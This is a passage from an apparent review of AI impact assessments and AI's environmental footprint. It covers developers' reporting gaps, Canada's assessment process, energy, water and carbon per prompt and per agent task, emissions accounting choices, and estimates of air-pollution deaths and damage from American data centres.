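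Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject. A paper on bias, for example, was likely to cover bias in detail, whereas the researchers scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, whether or not it was meant to cover them.

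The evidence for a decline in environmental reporting is more convincing. Weighted by the number of models, Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores average about 1.7 for 2022, 0.6 for both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 for the first three quarters of 2025. The mix of developers changed over this period, and the 2022 figure covers only 17 models, but the researchers also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. Scores also differed widely between developers, with Meta's models averaging 2.75 and those of Anthropic and Mistral averaging 0.

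Technical difficulty cannot explain much of the decline, since developers had reported these impacts before. One interviewee said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies avoid reporting anything that might make them look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Outsiders cannot measure the electricity used to train a model, although they can test it for bias by asking it questions. Developers themselves may lack some of the information needed to calculate emissions, which depend partly on the local electricity supply, because some companies that rent out computing power will not reveal where their data centres are.

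The scores for culture are almost impossible to interpret because the closest subject, "sensitive content", covers hate speech and violence as well as sensitivity to cultural variation. It was the most consistently reported of the seven subjects, which one interviewee attributed to companies' worries about their reputation. A developer could score well by testing for racist insults in English without checking whether the model's advice fits the norms of any community outside the United States.

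Reuel and colleagues did not score public health. They left out effects on people and society because these depend on how an organization uses a model, which the model's developer may not know. This is a reasonable limit for a study of developers, but it means the ministry would have to find out for itself whether patients delay seeing a doctor, while relying on the model company for the energy figures.

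### Whether assessments change decisions

Many assessments are arguably just paperwork. Article 27 requires an organization to assess a system and report the results, but does not forbid it to use the system if the results are bad. Canada's process has had weak outside checks. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments did not have to release information about completed peer reviews, and that the rules did not specify when the reviews should take place. It also found the deadline for publishing assessments unclear. The government has since tried to improve the process, and its guide to peer review (Government of Canada, 2025) presents publication as a way to increase transparency.

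Much of this is modelled on environmental impact assessment, which American federal agencies have had to carry out for their major actions since 1970. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered a Forest Service permit for a ski resort that threatened air quality and a herd of deer. It ruled that the agency did not need a complete plan for reducing the damage, because the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can therefore lawfully go ahead with a project after publishing an assessment that predicts serious harm.

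Even so, environmental assessments affect projects. They tend to lead to changes, such as a different route for a road or better pollution controls, much more often than to refusals. Opponents can sue over an incomplete assessment, and the threat of delay gives an agency a reason to deal with objections early. Some of the effect is hard to measure, because a developer may drop a harmful design before submitting anything, and nobody can observe what developers would have proposed without the law.

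Canada's tool has two features that could make a similar difference. The impact level determines what a department must do, so a high score has consequences even if officials would rather ignore it. Departments also publish their assessments. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans are among those that have assessed their systems. Daly (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, used published assessments to study how federal bodies use the technology, and found that it rarely, if ever, replaces human decision-making. That would have been harder for outsiders to establish without the assessments. But Daly did not test whether the assessments changed any decisions, and there is little direct evidence that they did.

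Outside audits would reduce the problem of organizations judging themselves. *Impact Matters!* describes an audit method meant for researchers, campaign groups and public bodies. They interview a project's staff once the system is in use and rate the system's social, environmental and economic impacts. The method has no legal force, and auditors apply it after developers have made the most important design decisions.

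Canada's rules require departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes into use. A researcher could compare the two versions to see whether departments whose systems first scored badly later added safeguards, narrowed the system's purpose or abandoned it. But departments only have to publish the final results, so the public record may omit the early versions and any projects they abandoned.

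## Energy, carbon, water and materials

An environmental footprint is all the resources an activity uses and the pollution it causes, within a stated system boundary. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) compares two ways of measuring it. A carbon footprint covers only greenhouse gases, measured in grams or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which expresses each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A life-cycle assessment also covers other kinds of damage, such as water use, toxicity and the depletion of minerals, and follows a product from raw materials to disposal, but it needs data that AI companies and chip makers mostly do not publish.

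For the electricity that a system uses, Kim and colleagues give two formulas:

energy = power × running time × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity generated. It depends on the mix of coal, gas, nuclear and renewables. For example, a server that draws 1 kilowatt for 10 hours in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1 accounts for 11 kWh of electricity use. At a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, this results in 4.4 kilograms of CO2e.

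These are operational emissions. Embodied emissions come from making and disposing of the equipment. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, traces the hardware from mining through chip manufacture and data centre construction to electronic waste.

Few developers have tried to measure the full environmental footprint of their models. The French company Mistral AI commissioned a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 and published the results in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). The totals were 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and mineral depletion equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. Mistral describes these totals as the footprint of training but also as the footprint "after 18 months of usage", so they may include some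 use of the model.

The antimony unit weights each mineral by its reserves and by how fast people are extracting it. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, so Mistral's total corresponds to about 280 kilograms of gold. A kilogram of copper counts as less than a milligram of antimony. The unit does not measure pollution around mines or from discarded servers. Mistral also had to approximate the effects of making the specialized chips, because nobody has compiled a reliable inventory of them.

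### What one prompt uses

The most detailed measurement comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues metered the machines that run the Gemini chatbot (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds. It emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

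The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of the electricity, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads together used another 0.02 Wh. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the result fell to 0.10 Wh. They left out training, data storage, the internet outside Google's network and the user's own device.

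Multiplying Gemini's median energy per prompt by the number of prompts can give the wrong total. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, and 40% go to a large one that uses 5 Wh. The median is then 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 2.1 Wh. The mean would give the right total, but Google did not publish it. Google reported that the median fell 33-fold in a year, but with this method the median could also fall if Google sent more prompts to smaller models.

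Shaolei Ren, whose research on AI's water use Google cites, objected that Google compared its own figure, which covers only water used at data centres, with the highest of Ren's totals, which also include water used to generate electricity (Digital Watch, *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*). According to Windows Central, Ren also criticized the lack of information about the median prompt. Masley replied in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that coverage of this criticism wrongly suggests to readers that prompts use enough water to worry about.

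Ren is right about the comparison, and Masley about the individual user. Mistral's assessment covers much more than Google's and gives 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply, over 170 times Google's figure. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) Even so, a hundred such replies would take only 4.5 litres. The average American uses about 1,600 litres a day, according to an estimate quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026).

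Other estimates of the electricity for a short answer are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 Wh without explaining the method. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large openly available models running under commercial conditions, with half of the queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It found that well-known estimates based on less efficient conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. Commercial services use less energy per request because they process many requests together.

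In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) finds that five independent estimates for standard chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. This is fairly good evidence for short answers, although Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI and have an interest in a low figure.

Including the energy used to develop the model raises the figure. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organization Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the development energy. The size of that share depends on whether development means only the final training run, and on how many answers the model will give before it is retired, which developers do not disclose. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has figures, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development,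 and much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

### Why agents use so much more

The standard query in the study by Oviedo and colleagues produces about 300 tokens. Some models produce more because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Mytton reports in *Energy use of AI inference* that median energy use per query rises from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh when a query has 5,000 tokens.

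Agents can use far more than that. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and checking the results. At each step the model receives everything the agent has gathered so far. The median input for coding requests to GitHub Copilot was 68,000 tokens, compared with roughly 1,000 in ordinary chat, according to data cited in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). About 63,000 of those tokens were in a cache, which stores earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again.

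Developers of the leading models publish no energy figures for agents, so users have made their own estimates. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimates of the energy used by long queries and assumed that energy use is proportional to token price. On that assumption, an output token uses five times as much energy as a new input token, and a cached token uses a tenth as much as a new input token. Couch, who calls the calculation "napkin math", applied these rates to logs from the coding agent Claude Code and estimated 41 Wh for a median session and 1,300 Wh for a median working day.

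In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather recorded heavier use, with 1,138 prompts to Claude Code leading to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Three published conversion methods gave broadly similar results, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two of them infer energy from prices and all three needed an assumption about cached tokens, which made up 96% of the total.

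Bahi's database also gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent. This figure does not independently confirm the estimate, because the database's only sources on agents are Couch and Hausfather.

| Unit of work | Electricity | Source and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues; running the model |
| Standard query to a large model | 0.31 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues; running the model |
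| Prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky; includes a share of development |
| Query with long reasoning | 3.9 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues; running the model |
| Session with a coding agent | 41 Wh | Couch; running the model |
| One prompt to a coding agent | 150 Wh | Hausfather; running the model |

Both agent estimates come from individual professionals, so they do not describe a typical user. Similar estimates made from other people's logs could also be too low. Some agents hand work to subordinate agents, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, found that the main agent's records understate the subordinates' token use by a factor of ten. An assessor also cannot rely on asking the agent beforehand, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' predictions of how many tokens a task would take correlated only weakly to moderately with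 actual use.

### Which emissions to count

Companies calculate the emissions from their electricity use in two main ways. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the data centre is. Market-based accounting also credits the company for clean electricity it has bought by contract. Google's emissions in 2024 were 345 grams per kWh by the location-based method and 94 grams per kWh by the market-based method.

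Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure. With the location-based one, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03. Embodied emissions from hardware, at 0.01 grams, are about 30% of the footprint under market-based accounting but only 11% under location-based accounting.

The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that Google's method makes its numbers look better without reducing emissions from the data centre. This is true, but a contract can reduce emissions elsewhere if it leads to a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. If someone would have built the wind farm anyway, the contract only changes who can take credit for it. Timing also matters because solar power bought under an annual contract cannot run a data centre at night. Mistral used location-based accounting and recommends it for future assessments.

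Both methods have trouble with data centres that generate their own power. About 30% of planned data centre capacity in the United States would be powered this way, nearly three quarters of it with natural gas, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the software company Watershed. This electricity does not pass through the grid, so the grid's average carbon intensity does not include it, and there is no agreed way to attribute its emissions to the AI company's customers.

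Analysts must also choose between average and marginal emissions. Average emissions are a grid's total emissions divided by all the electricity it produces. Marginal emissions are those of the extra generation needed to meet extra demand. If a grid gets half its power from nuclear stations, which emit almost nothing, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh, the average is about 200 grams. But if the nuclear stations already run at full capacity, gas plants will supply all the power for a new data centre, and the marginal figure is 400 grams. Over several years, the marginal figure may change, depending on whether the new demand leads companies to build gas plants or solar farms.

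An assessor needs the marginal figure to estimate how a system changes emissions, because the baseline is the same grid without the system's demand. The average figure is better for dividing responsibility for past emissions. It is also much easier to obtain, because nobody can directly observe which power station would have produced less without one customer's demand.

### From one answer to a yearly total

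Suppose the health ministry's chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a day and gives six answers in each. That is 300,000 answers a day, or 109.5 million a year. Total energy use depends on the mean energy per answer. Mytton reports that a billion standard queries in the study by Oviedo and colleagues use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, a mean of 0.73 Wh per query, which is more than twice the median. At that rate, the chatbot uses about 80,000 kWh a year, as much as seven or eight average American households.

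This electricity causes 28 tonnes of emissions a year at 345 grams per kWh, or 7.5 tonnes at Google's market-based figure. If every answer had the footprint of Mistral's 400-token reply, the total would be 125 tonnes. That footprint includes hardware manufacture, but this does not fully explain the higher total, because the models and power supplies also differ.

The range for water is even wider. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres for each kWh their computers use. At that rate, the chatbot would consume about 84 cubic metres a year, compared with about 4,900 based on Mistral's figure.

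Estimates for companies vary in a similar way. In an example from Watershed's white paper, a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI has estimated emissions of 13.4 tonnes based on spending, but 3.2 to 5.4 tonnes based on the number of tokens. Training accounts for 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model processes over its lifetime.

Even 125 tonnes is a small amount for a national health service. If a tenth of the queries needed long reasoning, electricity use would more than double. Replacing the chatbot with an agent that looked up patient records and checked its own advice could increase it much more.

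### How much electricity AI uses in total

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%.

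Growth is more concentrated in the United States. The June 2026 update of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 649 TWh by 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. The laboratory starts from planned shipments of computer equipment and models how much power each device will use. The estimate is most sensitive to how heavily the machines are used. Assuming that AI servers are busier and use more power when idle raises it to 782 TWh, whereas assuming more AI chips raises it only to 664 TWh.

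In another scenario, AI chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than expected, and the estimate falls to 590 TWh because fewer of them are running at any one time. But replacing chips sooner requires more mining and manufacturing for the same years of service and creates more waste, so electricity use is an incomplete measure of environmental damage.

The forecasts from the IEA and Berkeley Lab are hard to reconcile. If both central estimates were right, the United States would account for over two thirds of the world's data centre electricity use in 2030, up from roughly two fifths in recent years. All other countries together would use about 300 TWh, little if any more than they do today. Either the US estimate is too high, the world estimate is too low, or the two are based on different definitions of a data centre.

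Data centres also run video streaming, cloud storage and ordinary business software, so these totals include more than AI. The IEA reports that electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI servers will use 31% of data centres' electricity in 2026, or about 175 TWh. Ostrovsky writes that AI accounts for "only a few percent" of American electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12%.

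The more activities a study counts as part of AI's footprint, the larger AI's estimated share of global emissions. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) attributes 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to AI, which Kolasi and Damiani say is more than five times what others have reported. The IEA put data centres of every kind at less than 1% of global CO2 emissions in 2025. An assessor should not divide an emissions figure from one of these studies by a global total from the other.

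### Small per prompt, large in total

People who disagree about AI's environmental impact often quote different figures that are both correct. Bahi's simple rule for connecting them is that a billion people each using 1 Wh a day use 0.365 TWh a year. If each of them got ten standard chatbot answers a day, at a mean of 0.73 Wh per answer, the total would be 2.7 TWh a year, about half a percent of what data centres used in 2025. If 20 million people used agents as heavily as Hausfather, at 3 kWh a day each, they would use 22 TWh a year, eight times as much as the billion chatbot users.

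The IEA also concludes that simple uses take little electricity. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI query, they would use less than 4 TWh a year in total. The large totals must therefore come mostly from other sources, including model development, video generation, long reasoning, agents and computing unrelated to AI.

One side concludes that people should stop worrying about their chatbot use. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, argues that climate campaigners have limited time and energy, and that chatbots distract them from power stations, driving and meat, but accepts that data centres can harm the places around them and that future AI will be a problem. Not worrying about chatbots is good advice for someone trying to reduce a personal footprint. Hausfather estimates that even a year of heavy agent use causes about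 370 kilograms of CO2e, or 2% of an average American's emissions.

The other side looks at how the totals are changing. Google's total emissions rose by 11% in 2024 because of its supply chain, even as its energy use per prompt fell, according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*. Schön and colleagues note that they were 51% higher than in 2019. Google does many things besides AI, so these figures do not isolate AI's effect, but they show that total emissions can rise even when each prompt uses less energy.

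These inferences conflict only when people apply them to the wrong decision. The environmental impact per prompt is useful to a person deciding whether to ask a question. A government deciding whether to permit a data centre, or a company deciding whether to add AI to every search, needs to know the total impact. Mytton suggests measuring energy per completed task instead of per prompt, which would make comparisons fairer when an agent completes in one prompt a task that would otherwise take twenty.

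### Emissions avoided and emissions induced

AI can also reduce emissions, for instance by helping a factory waste less heat or a grid make better use of wind power. The avoided emissions are the difference between actual emissions and a baseline of what the factory or grid would have emitted without AI. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy in 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is far more than data centres are likely to use.

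This is an estimate of potential savings, though, and achieving them depends on overcoming barriers to adoption such as a lack of digital skills and data. Ostrovsky also points out that many of the savings would come from older kinds of machine learning and not from language models. Those savings are not a reason to approve a chatbot. Some uses of AI also increase emissions, since AI can make oil and gas cheaper to find and extract.

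Avoided emissions can matter even for the ministry. Some patients might use the chatbot instead of driving to a clinic. If the round trip is 10 kilometres in a car that emits 250 grams per kilometre, replacing one trip in about every 1,650 conversations would offset the 28 tonnes from the chatbot's electricity. But speakers of two of the languages could already telephone a nurse, so some of those trips would not have happened even without the chatbot. The chatbot might also send worried people to clinics they would not otherwise have visited. The net effect on emissions depends far more on how the chatbot changes patients' travel than on exactly how much energy a prompt uses.

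When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people often use more of it, which cancels out part of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if people end up using more energy than before. Hausfather suggests that the Jevons paradox is happening with AI, because total energy consumption has risen even though the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved about 150-fold since 2016.

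The trend fits the Jevons paradox but does not prove it. Models also became much more capable over those years, so people would probably have used them more even without efficiency gains. To measure the rebound, a researcher would have to estimate how much of the extra use came from lower costs. Oviedo and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that better models, software and hardware could reduce energy use per query by a factor of 8 to 20, much as efficiency gains once limited the growth of energy use in ordinary data centres. Their forecast does not cover how many queries there will be.

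AI could also raise energy use by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this would add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. The possible savings of 3% fall within that range, but we can't subtract one figure from the other because they are based on different levels of AI adoption, and the savings are a share of final consumption rather than of demand. The IEA considers energy policy and technology much more important than either effect.

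Only 11% of the environmental studies reviewed by Luna Carmeno and colleagues cover systemic effects such as rebound and economic growth. Studies of energy use and CO2 emissions make up 72% of the sample, and less than 5% of the studies consider water. The review's main searches ended in December 2024, before coding agents became common. Schön and colleagues focus on systemic risks, including rebound and the danger of locking industries into harmful practices, but they rely on a literature review and six interviews and do not estimate the size of the effects.

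### Water on the hottest day

Data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water or by blowing air over coils. The second method uses little or no water but more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how cooling data centres affects public water systems in the United States. It distinguishes withdrawal, all the water taken from a source, from consumption, the part that does not return, for example because it evaporates. Data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water.

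The power stations and chip factories that supply the AI industry also use water. Generating a data centre's electricity typically takes more water than the centre uses on site, but most of it is not drinking water. The water used on site usually comes from the same treatment plants and pipes that supply nearby homes.

Data centres' yearly water use is modest at the national level. If they go on using water as intensively as in 2024, Han and colleagues expect them to account for 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals from public systems in 2030. But many data centres need most of their water on a few very hot days. Their highest daily use is often 6 times their average, and sometimes more than 10 times.

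Two data centres could each use 365 million gallons of water a year but need different amounts of capacity in treatment plants, pumps and pipes. If one draws a million gallons every day and the other draws little in winter but 6 million gallons on the hottest day of the summer, the second needs six times as much capacity. It needs that capacity when residents are also using the most water.

Many towns have little water to spare. In a national survey from 2006, the most recent available, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In Newton County, Georgia, a company asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority replied, "we just don't have the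 water". A data centre in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when its allocation of 8 million gallons a day becomes available.

Han and colleagues estimate that data centres across the United States will need between 697 and 1,451 million gallons a day of new water supply capacity by 2030. New York City's average supply is roughly 1,000 million gallons a day. If the industry reduces its water use per unit of computing by 10% a year, the estimate falls to between 227 and 604 million. These estimates are uncertain because operators rarely disclose their peak use, so Han and colleagues had to infer it from public records and planning documents.

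A data centre can avoid the problem by cooling with air, but this uses more electricity. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centres use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. An operator that reports using no water may therefore strain the grid more during a heatwave, when gas plants may have to supply the extra power and people nearby breathe their exhaust. Han and colleagues recommend that operators report their peak water use and that water and electricity utilities plan together, so that a data centre can draw more on whichever resource is less scarce at the time.

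## Air pollution from the electricity AI uses

Power stations that burn coal or gas emit sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot as well as carbon dioxide. Some of these gases turn into fine particles in the air, often hours later and hundreds of kilometres away. Particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, known as PM2.5, are the main cause of early death from air pollution, because they get deep into the lungs and contribute to heart and lung disease. Researchers can predict these deaths only statistically, so they estimate the number with a chain of models.

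Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, starts with the power rating of each of about 2,800 American data centres operating in 2025 and works step by step to a sum of money.

### From a power rating to a sum of money

The first formula gives a data centre's yearly electricity use in megawatt-hours (MWh):

electricity = power in kilowatts ÷ 1,000 × PUE × 8,760 × load factor

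A year has 8,760 hours. PUE adds cooling and other overheads to the power the computers use. The load factor is the average share of the data centre's capacity in use. Muller sets it at 55%, following guidance from the company that supplied the data.

The next formula converts electricity into emissions of each pollutant:

emissions = electricity × (regional emissions ÷ regional generation)

This is an average emission rate, not a marginal one.

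An air quality model called AP4 then estimates how much these emissions raise PM2.5 in every county. For each county and age group, Muller calculates the resulting deaths:

deaths = population × baseline risk of death × (1 − 1 ÷ e^(β × increase in PM2.5))

The number β measures how steeply the risk of death rises with PM2.5. Muller takes it from a long-running American Cancer Society study, in which the risk rose by about 6% for every additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre. If data centres add 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre in a county with a million adults, of whom 10,000 die each year, the formula gives about three more deaths a year. Nobody could detect three extra deaths among 10,000 by counting, so the estimate depends heavily on β. It also depends on the assumption, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares, that PM2.5 does some harm even below the legal limit.

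To express deaths in money, Muller uses the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate the value from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

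Muller values every life at $10 million, regardless of age or income. Counting years of life lost instead would give less weight to pollution, because it mostly kills older people.

Greenhouse gases need a separate calculation. The *social cost of carbon* is the present value of all the future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Muller's main estimate uses about $190 a ton and an alternative uses about $50. The US government published both figures within three years. The higher one draws on newer research into climate damage and discounts future damage at 2% a year instead of 3%. The discount rate makes a large difference over long periods, since $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today at 2% but only $5 at 3%.

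### What American data centres cost other people

Muller estimates that the data centres used about 250 TWh of electricity in 2025 and caused $24.6 billion of external damage. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion, or about 80%, and air pollution for $4.6 billion. Using the lower social cost of carbon reduces the total to $9.9 billion but doesn't change the emissions or the deaths from air pollution.

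Other assumptions also change the total. If data centres run at 75% of capacity, it is $33.6 billion. If PM2.5 is as deadly as another well-known study found, damage from air pollution more than doubles, to $10.7 billion. Muller's published range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Combining the higher load with the deadlier PM2.5 would give a total of about $42 billion.

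These totals cover everything data centres do. Muller attributes 15% to AI, based on an earlier estimate of AI's share of data centres' electricity use. That comes to 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of damage. Cryptocurrency mining sites cause $5.2 billion. The figure for AI is the least certain in the paper and probably out of date. If AI's share were 31%, as Gartner forecasts for data centres worldwide in 2026, the damage would be $7.6 billion. Data centres that companies had planned by late 2025 would add $21 billion to the total for all computing.

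An assessor can use Muller's averages to roughly estimate the damage from one site. Suppose a data centre has computers that draw 100 megawatts (MW) at full capacity and a PUE of 1.2. At a load factor of 55%, it uses about 578,000 MWh a year. At the national average of about $98 of damage per MWh, the site causes about $57 million of damage a year, including about $46 million from greenhouse gases. The other $11 million comes from air pollution and corresponds to roughly one death a year.

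The site's location could change the result considerably. The same electricity would cause $88 million of damage at Iowa's average rate and $38 million at Oregon's. In six of the ten states where data centres cause the most damage, the damage per MWh is greater than the price commercial customers pay.

The health ministry's chatbot is tiny by comparison. At the average American damage per MWh, the 80 MWh of electricity it uses each year would cause about $7,800 of damage, including $1,500 from air pollution. At that rate, it would take almost 7,000 years to cause one expected death.

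### Why the estimates differ

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024, since updated) estimates that the health costs of American data centres could exceed $20 billion a year by 2028. This is close to Muller's total, but it leaves out greenhouse gases and assumes that data centres will use 580 TWh, more than twice as much as in Muller's estimate for 2025. If they use only 325 TWh in 2028, the estimated health cost is $11.7 billion.

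| Study | Year and electricity use | Effects included | Deaths a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | 2025, 251 TWh | Greenhouse gases; deaths from PM2.5 | About 460, at $10 million each | $24.6 billion, including $4.6 billion from air pollution |
| Han and colleagues | 2023, 176 TWh | Deaths and illness from air pollution | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Han and colleagues | 2028, 580 TWh | Deaths and illness from air pollution | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

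The fairest comparison is the cost of air pollution per MWh, which is about $18 for Muller and $38 for Han and colleagues in 2023. Both studies use average emission rates, so that choice doesn't explain the difference. Han and colleagues use COBRA, an EPA screening model, which assumes that PM2.5 is between 1.1 and 1.9 times as deadly as in Muller's main estimate. COBRA also includes ozone and illnesses such as asthma, and its health costs come to about $15 million per death. Its emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, which Han and colleagues acknowledge could make the results substantially uncertain.

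They also include the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, which Muller leaves out. These generators account for only $0.5 billion of the cost in 2023, assuming they emit 10% of what their permits allow. A long power cut could raise that figure. If every data centre generator in Virginia emitted as much as its permit allows, the health cost from that state alone would be $2.2 billion to $3 billion a year.

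*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, models the electricity grid in more detail. It simulates which power stations supply the data centres and combines the results with a full model of atmospheric chemistry. For 2023, it estimates 513 deaths from PM2.5 and another 137 from ozone. The worst effects are in the Midwest, where coal plants supply much of the extra power and ammonia in the air helps particles to form.

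All three studies suggest that several hundred people a year were dying early because of American data centres in the mid-2020s. Their agreement makes the order of magnitude more credible, but it doesn't confirm the link between PM2.5 and death, which all such models take from epidemiological studies. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres accounted for only 1.3% of the health costs of all fuel burned in American power stations, factories and buildings in 2023.

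### Who breathes the pollution, and whether siting matters

The health damage from data centres varies widely between places. Han and colleagues estimate that it averaged $47 per American household in 2023, but roughly $330, about seven times as much, in the worst-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because coal plants there supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Chen and colleagues also find that the deaths often occur far from the data centres responsible. An assessor who studied only the area around a data centre would therefore miss most of the harm from its grid electricity.

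Policies to influence where companies build data centres would do little to reduce the total pollution, according to Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*. They attribute about 97% of the growth in pollution expected between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use (the scale effect) and about 3% to changes in where the data centres are (the composition effect).

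The 97% does not support the conclusion, because the composition effect measures only the changes in location that companies have already announced, which happen to leave the average pollution per MWh almost unchanged. It does not measure what would happen if a government steered data centres to the cleanest regions. In Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data, the air pollution from one extra MWh causes about $4 of damage in the cleanest region and $17 in the dirtiest, so moving a data centre from the dirtiest to the cleanest would cut the damage by more than three quarters. The obstacles are practical, since the cleanest regions may lack spare power or land, and a large enough influx of data centres could make their electricity dirtier.

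Han and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of where to run computing can affect public health even after data centers are built. They simulated a technology company that could move computing between its 13 American sites, with each site able to use up to 1.5 times its normal electricity. Choosing sites to limit health damage reduced the estimated health cost by 26%, while choosing them to limit carbon emissions raised it by 3%, because a place with low carbon emissions can still have a coal plant upwind of a city. Real companies would have less freedom, since some computing has to run near users or particular data.

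The studies also use different emission rates. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use marginal rates and find that an average new data centre of about 100 MW causes $4.9 million of air pollution damage a year, less than half of the $11 million in the example above for almost the same amount of electricity. A marginal rate can be higher or lower than an average one. Because the studies use different air pollution models too, the difference between the two figures does not show how much the choice of rate matters.

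Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also looked at who lives near data centres. Companies tend to build them in thinly populated areas, and planned sites are even more rural. Unlike many other unwelcome facilities, data centres are not more common in poorer areas or in areas where fewer residents are white. However, these findings do not cover the people who breathe the exhaust from the power stations that supply the data centres.

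### A satellite study of gas turbines in Mississippi

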